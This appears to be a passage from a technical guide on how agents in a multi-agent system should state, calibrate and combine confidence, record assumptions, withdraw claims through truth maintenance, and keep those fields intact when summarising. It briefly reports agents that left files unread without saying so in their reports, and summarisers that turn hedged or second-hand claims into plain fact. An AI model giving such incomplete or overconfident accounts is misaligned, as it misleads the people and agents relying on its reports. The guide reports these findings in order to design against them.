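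## Stating and combining confidence

A receipt can prove that the tester's search returned no matches, but it can't show how likely it is that a caller exists somewhere the search didn't reach. The tester's estimate, 85%, is in the confidence field of c2. The release agent can use that number only if both agents mean the same thing by it and the tester's earlier estimates turned out roughly right.

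### What the number means

The field holds the probability that the claim in the same record is true. The record should also include a rule for deciding later whether the claim was true. Without one, two people could look at the same outage and disagree about whether the tester had been wrong. For example, c2 could count as false if, within 100 days, the gateway logs contain a call from code that was already running when the tester made the claim. That is long enough to catch a quarterly job. For c3, "safe" could mean no rollback and no incident traced to the change within 14 days.

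A confidence number doesn't measure the quality of the evidence behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no further research will change that. A tester that knows nothing about a service may also say 50%, but one search could move its estimate to 5% or 95%.

A claim's confidence is also separate from the chance that the whole task will succeed. The tester can be 99% sure of c1 even though c2 makes the release unlikely to succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes agents trained to state at every step how likely the entire attempt was to succeed. That estimate helps a supervisor decide whether to step in, but a receiver would be wrong to read it as confidence in the latest claim.

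### Calibration and the Brier score

A sender is calibrated if its claims come true as often as its numbers imply. Of the claims it states at 0.9, about 90% should be true, and the same should hold for every other value it uses. The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

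Suppose the tester states 100 claims at 0.95 and 80 of them are true. Each true claim contributes 0.05² and each false one 0.95², so the score is

(80 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025) / 100 = 0.1825.

If the tester had stated 0.80 each time, the score would have been

(80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16.

A sender can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If a claim has probability p and the sender states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. In the example, the two scores differ by 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 overstatement.

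The tester that gives every claim a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help identify the 20 false claims. Another tester might give 80 claims a confidence of 0.90, of which 72 are true, and 20 claims a confidence of 0.40, of which 8 are true. It is also calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.12. AUROC measures how well a tester ranks true claims above false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The first tester has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the second has 0.75.

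### How well models judge themselves

Models' stated confidence is usually too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed each finished patch, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
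|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and hardly separated good patches from bad ones. Copies that saw only the task, before any code was written, did slightly better at this, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. With 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates. All three models are about a year old.

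Results are much better for short factual claims. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and had them give a confidence with each answer. On the 99 questions kept, the AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.937, respectively. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise, but they are far above chance. The tester's c1 is more like a trivia answer than a verdict on a patch, while c3 is close to what the reviewers in the coding study had to judge. A receiver should therefore probably trust confidence rankings more for narrow claims than for broad judgements.

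An agent's stated confidence in the same answer can change with the wording of the prompt that asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence again in equivalent words, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. The prompt should therefore stay the same, and if it changes, the new confidence values should be treated as if they came from a different sender.

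Models also use only a small part of the confidence scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three small models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. They then trained one of the models with a reward for calibration. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Training had adjusted the confidence values the model already used but hadn't led it to use others, because training can't reward a value the model never outputs.

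The kind of source also seems to matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's average confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. With training to use web search, that average rose from 0.86 to 0.97 on one set of questions. With training to run code, it fell from 0.97 to 0.89 on a set of maths problems. The two tools were used on different kinds of question, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester that has found a reassuring web page may be overconfident.

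### Recalibrating from past outcomes

If the tester's claims at 95% come true 80% of the time, the runtime can replace 95 with 80. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to past claims:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here s is the stated number, q is the corrected probability, and a and b are the values that best fit the outcomes. The original number should stay in the record beside the corrected one:

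```json
"self_reported": {
  "confidence_percent": 85
},
"attested": {
  "recalibrated_percent": 70,
  "recalibrated_from": "140 settled absence claims stated at 80 to 90"
}
```

Here the runtime has used the simplest method, the share of similar past claims that were true. With 140 past claims, the 70% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, compared with about 20 points if there were only 20 claims.

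Recalibration corrects the level of confidence estimates but adds no information about which claims are true. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to cut the average gap between stated and actual success from 42 points to 1. Platt scaling fits a rising curve, which keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC remains 0.58. The corrected estimates would mostly be near 35%, which is accurate on average but gives little help in choosing between patches.

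The correction also stops working when the conditions behind the past outcomes change. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing calibrator on groups of agents that communicated in a pattern missing from its training data. The calibrator's average error rose from 7.1 to 15.8 percentage points. A new model version, a different search tool or an unfamiliar kind of task could have the same effect. After such a change, the runtime should mark the corrected number "unknown" until enough new claims have settled.

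Past outcomes may also be a biased sample. If the release agent never releases a change, nobody learns whether it was safe, so the record for claims like c3 covers only changes that some receiver accepted. The gateway logs can show whether c2 is true even if the change is never released, so claims like c2 are more useful for recalibration.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several frontier models, though not all, learned from their own record to be less overconfident on coding tasks, which improved their decisions. A designer who tries this still needs to score the new confidence estimates against actual results.

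### Multiplying along a chain

Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps to be right and each has a probability of 0.95. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.50 if no two steps ever fail together, because the ten 5% risks then add up. It is 0.95 if the steps always fail together. In general, the chance that all of the steps hold lies between

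max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) and min(pᵢ).

The tester's judgement c3 rests on c1 at 0.99, c2 at 0.85 and the assumption that staging matches production. If the tester gives that assumption 0.95, the product of the three is 0.80, which is the confidence it stated for c3. Dependence between the three could put the result anywhere from 0.79 to 0.85, so it hardly matters here, but it matters much more in long chains.

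The product is the chance that all the premises hold, which isn't quite the chance that the conclusion is true. The release might go well even if staging differs from production in some harmless way, or it might fail for a reason outside the premises, such as a surge in traffic. A sender that states a confidence for c3 should account for both possibilities.

Another weakness of multiplying confidence over a whole run is that the product can mostly measure the run's length. Matsnev (2026) showed this in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* by replacing GPT-5.1's confidence at each step with random numbers. On simulated household tasks, the product of the real confidences separated successful from failed runs very well, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, but random numbers did about as well, at 0.92 to 0.94. Longer runs have smaller products, and on these tasks they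 also failed more often. The effect was weaker on shopping tasks and small on simulated websites.

Hathidara found the same problem. Training raised the AUROC of the agents' predictions from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained agents in two of the three environments. The agents' predictions retained some predictive power after Hathidara controlled for both. Anyone who evaluates a combined score should compare it with run length alone.

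### Counting evidence once

When several reports bear on the same claim, it is easier to work with odds. A report favours a claim 4 to 1 if an agent would be four times as likely to send it when the claim is true as when it is false. For independent reports,

final odds = starting odds × strength of report 1 × strength of report 2.

Starting from even odds, two such reports give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. If both reports only repeat the same source, the second adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 4/5, or 0.80. This was the case for the documentation agent and the support agent, whose reports both traced back to one blog post.

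A stated confidence reflects both the sender's evidence and what it believed beforehand, so it doesn't by itself show how strong the evidence is. Suppose 90% of old endpoints have no outside users, and two agents that have checked nothing each report 90% confidence that a particular old endpoint has none. A receiver that treats each report as 9-to-1 evidence will multiply the odds by 81, although neither agent has found out anything. The receiver should start from the 90% base rate and count only the evidence that each agent adds.

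Agents can also share errors without sharing a document. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek repeated the same wrong answer all three times for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, even three different models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks before any work began, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

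### How communication distorts agreement

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence if they read each other's answers before replying. Huang and colleagues made 20 agents by combining four small models with five prompting styles. The agents answered benchmark questions alone and in four communication patterns, and the researchers measured how strongly pairs of agents tended to be right or wrong together.

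| Condition | Added correlation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent reads all earlier answers | 17.9 |
| Debate, where all agents read each other's answers once | 11.8 |
| Same underlying model | 10.4 |
| Tree, where answers pass upwards in pairs | 6.8 |
| Hub, where one agent reads the others' separate answers | 1.2 |
| Same prompting style | 0.9 |

These figures are in addition to a correlation of 35 points between agents that had different models and prompts and answered alone. The estimate for a shared model is doubtful, since dropping it from the analysis barely changed the fit. But giving agents different prompts clearly did little to make their errors independent. When agents answered questions about common misconceptions in a chain, 32% of those that had been right alone became wrong.

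When agents communicate, their vote can look too certain. When they work alone, the wrong ones often give different answers, so the leading answer may deserve more confidence than its share of the vote. Huang and colleagues built CAGE-CAL to correct both errors. For each question, it represents the agents as a network that records who read whose answer, who gave which answer, and which agents tended to fail together on similar questions. It builds a second network from a run in which the same agents answered alone. A trained model compares the two networks and estimates the probability that the group's answer is right.

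CAGE-CAL's average error was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 18.0 for the raw vote share and 7.1 for the best earlier calibrator. Its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.73 for both others. On a communication pattern it wasn't trained on, its error rose only to 6.6 points. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the first network. Adding the run without communication raised the AUROC by less than one point, so a team that skips this second run would probably lose little. CAGE-CAL needs past questions with known answers. A simpler precaution is to have the runtime record each agent's answer and confidence before that agent sees any other agent's.

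*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) produces one uncertainty score for a whole multi-agent run. It starts from the probability the model assigned to the words of each message. When an agent revises its answer after reading others, its score moves towards that of the new message, and moves further if the other agents' messages had high scores. UMAS then averages the scores over the run. It needs no extra model calls, and its AUROC was 10.5 points higher on average than that of the best alternative in each test.

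Most of that gain came from averaging over every message instead of scoring only the last one. The adjustment for other agents' credibility is less reliable, because an agent that is confidently wrong counts as credible. The resulting score ranks runs by how uncertain they look, which could help a person decide which ones to inspect first. It can't go in the confidence field, because it isn't the probability that any particular claim is true.

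### Confidence laundering

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty is lost when one agent passes a decision to another. An agent choosing a search query may give the best one a probability of 0.95, or it may give three queries probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. In both cases it sends only the top query, so the next agent can't tell a firm choice from a near tie. The paper calls it confidence laundering when an uncertain decision arrives in such a clean form that the receiver trusts it too much. For example, a complete API call looks ready to run, and a JSON field looks validated. The claim records in this design could have the same effect.

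A confidence score helps, but Shi and colleagues argue that one number is not enough. From a score of 85%, the release agent can't tell whether the tester doubted the search term, the coverage or the request itself, and each doubt calls for a different response. Matsnev's experiments support this. Agents on five models reported separately how sure they were of their next action and how unclear the request was. On household tasks, half of which had a detail missing, their F1 score for asking the user at the right times was 73% higher than that of agents that gave one number. F1 combines the share of unclear requests an agent caught with the share of its questions that were necessary. But with the extra fields, average task success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

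Shi and colleagues propose that a model pass on information from its internal state, the arrays of numbers it computes while producing an answer. The version that shares the least converts these arrays into a risk score. A richer version converts them into a few vectors that the receiving model processes alongside its text, and the fullest sends part of the internal state directly.

Models' internal states seem to hold information that the models don't put into words. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the stated confidence of a small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.55, while a simple classifier that read its internal states reached about 0.80. Shi and colleagues tested their proposal on a small Qwen model that answered questions using web search. A predictor given the internal states identified uncertain answers better than one given a score or a written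 explanation. But they counted an answer as uncertain if the model's answers varied when it was asked 20 times, so a mistake repeated all 20 times would count as certain. The test therefore doesn't show that internal states help a receiver catch consistent errors.

But a person can't read these vectors or hold a sender to them, and a judge can't compare them with a log. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also need access to the models' internals and compatibility between sender and receiver, which makes it hard to use with closed models or between companies. They recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the result. For most systems, the other fields of the claim record are a better solution because they record the doubt in words that a person or a program can act on.

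### Training agents to use the number

A good number is wasted if the receiver ignores it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained both sides, in a method called MASCAL. The sender answers part of a question, writes a short analysis of how reliable its answer is, and then produces a probability. Software calculates this from the model's scores for two marker tokens, H and L:

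c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_H − z_L)))

Training rewards the sender for correct answers and for probabilities that match the outcomes. The receiver then trains on the sender's real reports, including wrong ones. The software hides the sender's probability and checks which words of the receiver's output become more or less likely, to find where the receiver relies on it. Those words get more weight in training.

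On questions that required several web documents, a pair of agents trained this way answered 59.0% correctly, compared with 47.5% for a pair trained without stated confidence and 50.5% for a single trained agent. When Fan and colleagues hid the sender's confidence from the trained receiver, accuracy fell to 50.0%, and when they replaced it with random numbers, accuracy fell to 49.3%. The receiver also searched more when the sender's confidence was low. In a task where the receiver reviewed a complete maths solution, hiding the confidence made little difference to accuracy because the receiver could judge the solution for itself, but random numbers lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 73.1%.

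A badly calibrated confidence score can be worse than none. Fan and colleagues tested a receiver that combined two reports, and removed the part of its training that directly corrected its own probabilities. Accuracy fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of agents that exchanged no confidence scores.

The way agents expressed their confidence also mattered: when they wrote it as ordinary text, accuracy in the first setup was only 50.0%. A team running an open model should therefore have its runtime calculate the probability from the token scores and write it into the record. MASCAL also needs training questions with known answers, and all its agents started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. With a closed model, the practical substitute is to recalibrate the stated number from past outcomes and give the receiver explicit rules for acting on it.

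## Stating assumptions and unknowns, and withdrawing claims when an assumption fails

The assumptions and unknowns fields record what could make a claim false. If the tester fills them in well, the release agent knows what to test before the release. A program can also work out which claims to withdraw if an assumption later fails.

### Assumptions, unknowns and disclaimers

| Entry | What the sender does | In the release example |
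|---|---|---|
| Claim | Vouches for a statement and gives its support | "No other service calls the endpoint" |
| Assumption | Relies on a statement it hasn't checked | "Staging matches production" |
| Unknown | Names a relevant question it hasn't answered | "Do the three unsearched repositories call it?" |
| Disclaimer | Warns that something may be wrong, without naming it | "There may be issues I am not aware of" |

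The sender should leave out any disclaimer that would fit equally well at the end of a different report, because the receiver can't test it or use it to decide which claim to doubt.

A sender can turn an unknown into an assumption without noticing. The tester lists the three unsearched repositories as an unknown under c2, but it also sends c3, "safe to release", which depends on none of those repositories calling the endpoint. By sending c3, the tester assumes that none of them does. Whenever a conclusion depends on a particular answer to an open question, the sender should list that answer as an assumption.

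### What makes an assumption usable

The release message gives a2 an identifier, a text and a note on what happens if it is false. To act on a2, the release agent also needs to know how to test it, which claims depend on it and who is responsible for it:

```json
{
  "id": "a2",
  "text": "Staging matches production.",
  "if_false": "c1 no longer supports c3.",
  "dependents": ["c3"],
  "test": "compare-config staging production",
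  "withdraw_if": "Any difference except host names and passwords.",
  "owner": "platform-team"
}
```

An assumption such as "the system is stable" can't be tested, so the sender should replace it with a narrower one. The runtime can list the claims that depend on each assumption, because every claim lists its assumptions. The owner is the person or team that would be the first to learn that the assumption had failed. This matters because an assumption can fail after the message arrives, much as PCM's out-of-date test passes were once correct.

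*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism similar to the `withdraw_if` field, built for agents that research questions on the web. The software keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, assumptions and commitments, which are conclusions the agent has accepted and builds on. For each commitment, it stores a trigger that sets how reliable and how strong contrary evidence must be to overturn it. When new evidence meets the trigger and belief in the claim has dropped far enough, the software withdraws the commitment and everything that depends only on it.

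DeepRewind also blocks commitments that look hard to undo. With GPT-4o as the agent, later evidence overturned an average of 14% of accepted commitments across three starting conditions, compared with 34% without DeepRewind. Most of that drop probably comes from the blocking, since a trigger acts only after the evidence arrives. Abaskohi and colleagues could not check DeepRewind's predictions of what each commitment would affect, because they had no correct answers to compare them with.

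### Not looked, not found, cannot be settled

An open question can mean that the sender never looked, that it looked and found nothing, or that nobody can answer it yet. A status field keeps these apart:

```json
"unknowns": [
  {
    "question": "Do the three unsearched repositories call it?",
    "status": "not_looked"
  },
  {
    "question": "Does any service assemble the address while running?",
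    "status": "not_found",
    "record": "call47"
  },
  {
    "question": "Will another team add a call before the release?",
    "status": "cannot_settle",
    "reason": "It depends on future commits."
  }
]
```

The release agent would respond to "not looked" by searching, to "not found" by judging how good the tester's search was, and to "cannot settle" by deciding whether to accept the risk. "Not found" therefore needs a pointer to the search. "Cannot settle" needs a reason, and the sender should use it only for questions that nobody in the company can answer now. If the tester lacks permission to read the three repositories, it should report "not looked", because another agent may have permission.

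A sender may also write "unknowns: none" when questions are still open. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents that left files unread usually did not make this clear in their reports. The runtime should therefore add the unknowns it can work out from its own log.

### Truth maintenance

Once the records list what each claim rests on, withdrawing claims is a problem computer scientists solved decades ago. In 1979 Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside a reasoning program. Whenever the reasoning program draws a conclusion, the system stores a justification, which lists the premises the conclusion follows from. It marks each statement as "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). In the simplest case, a statement is in if all the premises of at least one of its justifications are in. When a premise goes out, the system follows the links to the statements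 that depended on it and works out their marks again.

"Out" doesn't mean false. If the tester can no longer vouch for staging, c3 loses its support, but the release may still be safe.

The system also takes the recorded justifications as given and only makes the beliefs fit them. Doyle later pointed out that, contrary to what some people thought, it "does not maintain consistency of beliefs in any important sense". If the tester wrongly recorded that passing tests prove the absence of other callers, the system would keep c2 as long as c1 stood.

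Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time, which must be free of known contradictions. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed this restriction by labelling each statement with every set of assumptions under which it holds. Suppose a conclusion c follows from premises x₁ to xₙ, and L(x) is the label of x. To find the label of c, the program picks one set from each premise's label, joins them, and repeats this for every combination:

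L(c) = { E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ : Eᵢ ∈ L(xᵢ) }.

If c has several justifications, the program pools the results. It then drops any set that contains a smaller set in the same label, because the extra assumptions are unnecessary. It also drops any set that contains a "nogood", a set of assumptions known to conflict.

De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption is that one component works. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the components that prediction depends on must be faulty. The program can then choose its next measurement to help identify which.

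### What survives in the release example

To keep the example small, suppose that the company has confirmed a1, that the 41 repositories hold every service, and has ruled out addresses that a service assembles while running. The tester has searched 38 repositories. It has also queried the gateway's traffic log and found no requests to the endpoint in 100 days. Three assumptions remain:

- a2: staging matches production.
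- a3: the three unsearched repositories don't call the endpoint.
- a4: the traffic log covers all callers.

The justifications are

```
search of 38 repositories + a3   ->  c2
no requests in the log + a4      ->  c2
c1 + c2 + a2                     ->  c3
```

The test result, the search and the log query depend on none of the three assumptions. The labels are therefore

- L(c2) = { {a3}, {a4} }
- L(c3) = { {a2, a3}, {a2, a4} }.

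When someone withdraws an assumption, the program looks for a set in each label that doesn't contain it.

| Withdrawn | c1, tests pass | c2, no other callers | c3, safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | Stands | Stands | Loses its support |
| a3 | Stands | Stands on a4 | Stands on a2 and a4 |
| a4 | Stands | Stands on a3 | Stands on a2 and a3 |
| a3 and a4 | Stands | Loses its support | Loses its support |

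Because a2 is in both of c3's sets, c3 must be withdrawn if a2 fails. If the release agent has time for only one test and the assumptions seem equally doubtful, it should compare staging with production.

Withdrawing a3 is different from finding out that it is false. Suppose a developer finds that live code in one of the three repositories calls the endpoint. This directly contradicts c2, so the traffic log can't justify keeping it. It also shows that a4 is false, because the log contains no requests from that code. The release agent should then doubt every other claim that relied on the log.

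Nogoods are useful when new information is less certain. Suppose the billing team's wiki mentions a monthly job, in one of the three repositories, that calls the endpoint. The page may be old, so relying on it requires a further assumption, a5, that it is current. If a5 is true, a3 and a4 are false, so {a3, a5} and {a4, a5} are nogoods. An agent that accepts a5 has to give up c3, while an agent that rejects a5 can keep c3. Neither has to delete anything, and both can see that they disagree about whether the wiki page is current, which the billing team can tell them.

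Labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems get harder (DeCoste, 1991). If a conclusion needs ten claims and each has two independent supports, its label can contain 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets. The AGM theory, published in 1985 and named after its three authors, set out rules for how a rational agent should change its beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) reports that following those rules exactly is co-NP-complete in the worst case, which makes it impractical for large collections of beliefs. A message with a handful of claims is far below these limits.

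### Why a program should do the withdrawing

The release agent could read a withdrawal notice and work out the consequences itself, but models often withdraw too much. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and all the models chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority. In half the cases, B also had the highest score, so B was still the right answer.

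| Task | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| Tracking events in a story (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models were worse at keeping a justified answer than at changing an unjustified one. The low scores on the logic problems partly reflect their difficulty, since the models got only 53% to 63% right before any withdrawal, but difficulty does not explain the low scores on the candidate task.

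Brief reasoning before the answer raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answers that should stay the same by only 3.2 points on average across the tasks. Fine-tuning on a task added 32 to 53 points on that task, but a model trained to choose candidates gained only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks. The models are small and none is recent, so a current frontier model may do much better. Park and colleagues suggest external memory and symbolic reasoning as possible aids, and the label test in the release example is a simple case of both.

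Withdrawing too much can also cause losses. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three linked projects, in which an audit receipt for one project becomes invalid. Keeping the old plan gives an expected loss of 1/4. Resetting the first two projects reduces this to 1/8, and the remaining loss comes from sometimes repeating finished work. Changing only what depended on the receipt reduces the loss to zero. The figures depend on the weights in the example, but the order would be the same wherever repeating work causes some loss, though less than acting on a bad plan.

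In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) split the work between a language model and an ordinary program, as this evidence favours. The model reads each turn of a conversation and records what was observed, supposed or revised. The program tracks what each statement depends on, so that when one is withdrawn it can find the others that relied on it. In one of their scenarios, a team chooses a software design based on three assumptions. When one of these fails, the program has to flag the design decision but not an unrelated decision about access control.

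The program has to follow the links all the way. When it did, it found exactly the right dependents in all 64 scenarios with known dependencies, compared with 13 when it looked only one step ahead. GPT-4o also got all 64 right from a short text with just the relevant chain, and 61 from a record of 51,000 tokens. GPT-4o's task was to trace dependents, which is easier than deciding whether a conclusion has other support. The program's advantages here are that it gives the same answer every time and takes less than half a microsecond.

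In tests on long, open-ended conversations, such a map seemed to help only with questions that involved a revised premise. On those questions, models using the map scored 0.249 out of 1, compared with 0.202 for models that searched the conversation for relevant passages. On questions where every premise still stood, the scores were 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with search.

He and colleagues prove that their program finds every dependent it can reach through the links in the map, but it misses any dependency that nobody recorded. Each record also stands only if everything it rests on stands. If the tester put both routes to c2 into one record, withdrawing a3 would flag c2 even though the traffic log still supports it. To avoid this, the tester would need a separate record for each route, or a program that uses de Kleer's sets.

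### Who supplies the links

Two recent memory systems for agents get their dependency links from different sources. In tests of *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators supplied the links. PACMI marks outdated memories, follows the links to memories that depended on them, and warns the answering model when a question assumes an outdated fact. The tests covered 100 cases, each with six stored memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, while the best alternative made 29.

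The warning contributed much more to that result than the links did. Without the warning, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 questions with an outdated premise, compared with 3 when it was included. When the researchers stopped PACMI from following the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0574). With only six memories, the answering model usually received the new evidence anyway.

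PACMI never deletes a withdrawn memory, and message formats should do the same. PACMI answered all questions about the past correctly, while a rival system that had a model rewrite memories in place answered 42% correctly. If c3 loses its support, the runtime should change its status but keep the text, so that an engineer investigating an incident can see what the release agent relied on at the time.

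StateGraph, described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has to find the links between statements itself. A model first proposes pairs of statements that may be connected. For each pair, it then checks whether the second statement would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. This separates dependence from a shared topic. For example, "the endpoint returns invoices" and "no other service calls the endpoint" are both about the endpoint, but neither depends on the other. When a premise fails, StateGraph looks for other support before it withdraws the conclusion.

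StateGraph had an F1 score of 79.5% for identifying the conclusions to withdraw in 50 cases that the researchers wrote, compared with 64.3% for the best existing memory system. For conclusions three or more steps from the change, the scores were 75.1% and 49.1%. StateGraph wrongly withdrew 5.2% of valid statements. That share rose to 19.0% without the test of each link and to 21.0% without the search for other support.

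But StateGraph recovered the links themselves with an F1 of only 61.7%, and its first step proposed only 62.5% of the true links. The same model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps. Only ten cases were at the greatest depth, and the researchers did not record how many times they ran each configuration.

Recovering links afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for recording them when the sender makes the claim. The tester can record that it used the search to reach c2, because the claim record already has fields for this. A system like StateGraph is more useful for old conversations and for finding links that the sender left out.

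### Assumptions that the sender doesn't notice

A sender can list only the assumptions it notices. Coding agents, for example, routinely assume that their own earlier work is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real software projects. Each request started a new conversation but continued from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests checked every step, but the agents didn't learn the results.

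On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. That gap alone doesn't show that mistakes spread, because if every request had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time, and some agents repaired earlier mistakes along the way. Better evidence comes from giving agents the same request on different code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the code contained an undetected mistake from earlier work than when they started from the developers' own code. When tests had confirmed the agents' earlier work, they did nearly as well building on it as on the developers' code.

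Without a warning, the agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request. Telling them once that verification had failed and giving them one attempt at repair raised this to between 28% and 60%, and the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The repairs also broke previously passing tests in a further 3% to 9% of chains. If an agent had stated its assumption that the previous change was correct, that would not have fixed anything, but the recipient would have known to run a test before building on the change.

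A fixed checklist for each kind of claim can help catch unnoticed assumptions. For a release, the sender might have to state which version it started from and who checked that version, how the test environment differs from production, what its search left out, and what could change before the release. A checklist takes little effort and treats every sender alike. But it can't include assumptions its designer never thought of, and a model may answer with filler, though answers that point to a tool call are harder to fake than answers in prose.

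A second agent could look for assumptions instead, though BOBA's results on reviewers are discouraging. When ten models judged whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Looking for assumptions should be easier, because the reviewer only has to propose candidates that someone can then test. The reviewer could use StateGraph's question, asking whether c3 would still hold without each thing the tester took for granted. But if the reviewer misses assumptions at the rate StateGraph's first step missed links, more than a third will remain unlisted. A reviewer built on the tester's own model may also overlook the same assumptions as the tester.

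The runtime can find some omissions without using a model by comparing a claim's scope with the log. Claim c2 covers all services, but the log shows searches of only 38 of the company's 41 repositories. The runtime can record the other three as "not looked", whether or not the tester mentioned them. This works only if someone has listed everything that needs to be searched. If a service is in a repository missing from the company's list, the log looks complete even though a1 is false.

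A sensible approach is to run the log comparison on every message, require the checklist for claims that lead to action, and reserve the second agent for decisions that are hard to reverse. The log comparison can run every time because it takes almost no compute. When a release goes wrong because of an unlisted assumption, the company should add a question about that assumption to the checklist. If a program can answer the question from the log, the runtime should do so automatically.

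## Keeping the fields intact when agents summarise and forward

The release agent received the tester's assumptions because the tester wrote to it directly. Suppose a coordinator agent collects reports from the tester, the documentation agent and the support agent, and sends the release agent a summary. If the coordinator's model paraphrases the reports, it has to keep every field intact.

### Four ways to lose a field

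| What the coordinator does | What it received | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | The search found no calls to the endpoint | Nothing calls the endpoint |
| Compresses | No calls in 38 of 41 repositories | No calls in our repositories |
| Merges two claims | Tests passed; search for callers undetermined | Tests and caller search finished without problems |
| Turns testimony into fact | The coding agent reports that the mobile app uses version 2 | The mobile app uses version 2 |

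All four new sentences may be true, so a fact-checker might accept them. But the release agent can no longer tell how much to rely on them.

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example from agent memory, where an agent often reads its own earlier summaries. An agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system stores, as a plain fact, that Alice became an administrator on 3 August, and a later step gives her access she never had. In a set of stored memories labelled blind, losses of this kind made up 55% of the bad memories drawn from conversational hearsay and 7% of those drawn from business email. A coordinator's summary of what other agents reported is closer to hearsay than to business email.

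Sometimes the prompt encourages the model to drop hedges. The default prompt in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) asks for short standalone statements that a later agent can rely on. The paper's alternative prompt adds an instruction to keep any hedge and never turn a tentative claim into a settled one. The prompt in *MemCode* (2026) tells the model to combine fragments into one complete fact and has no rule about doubt.

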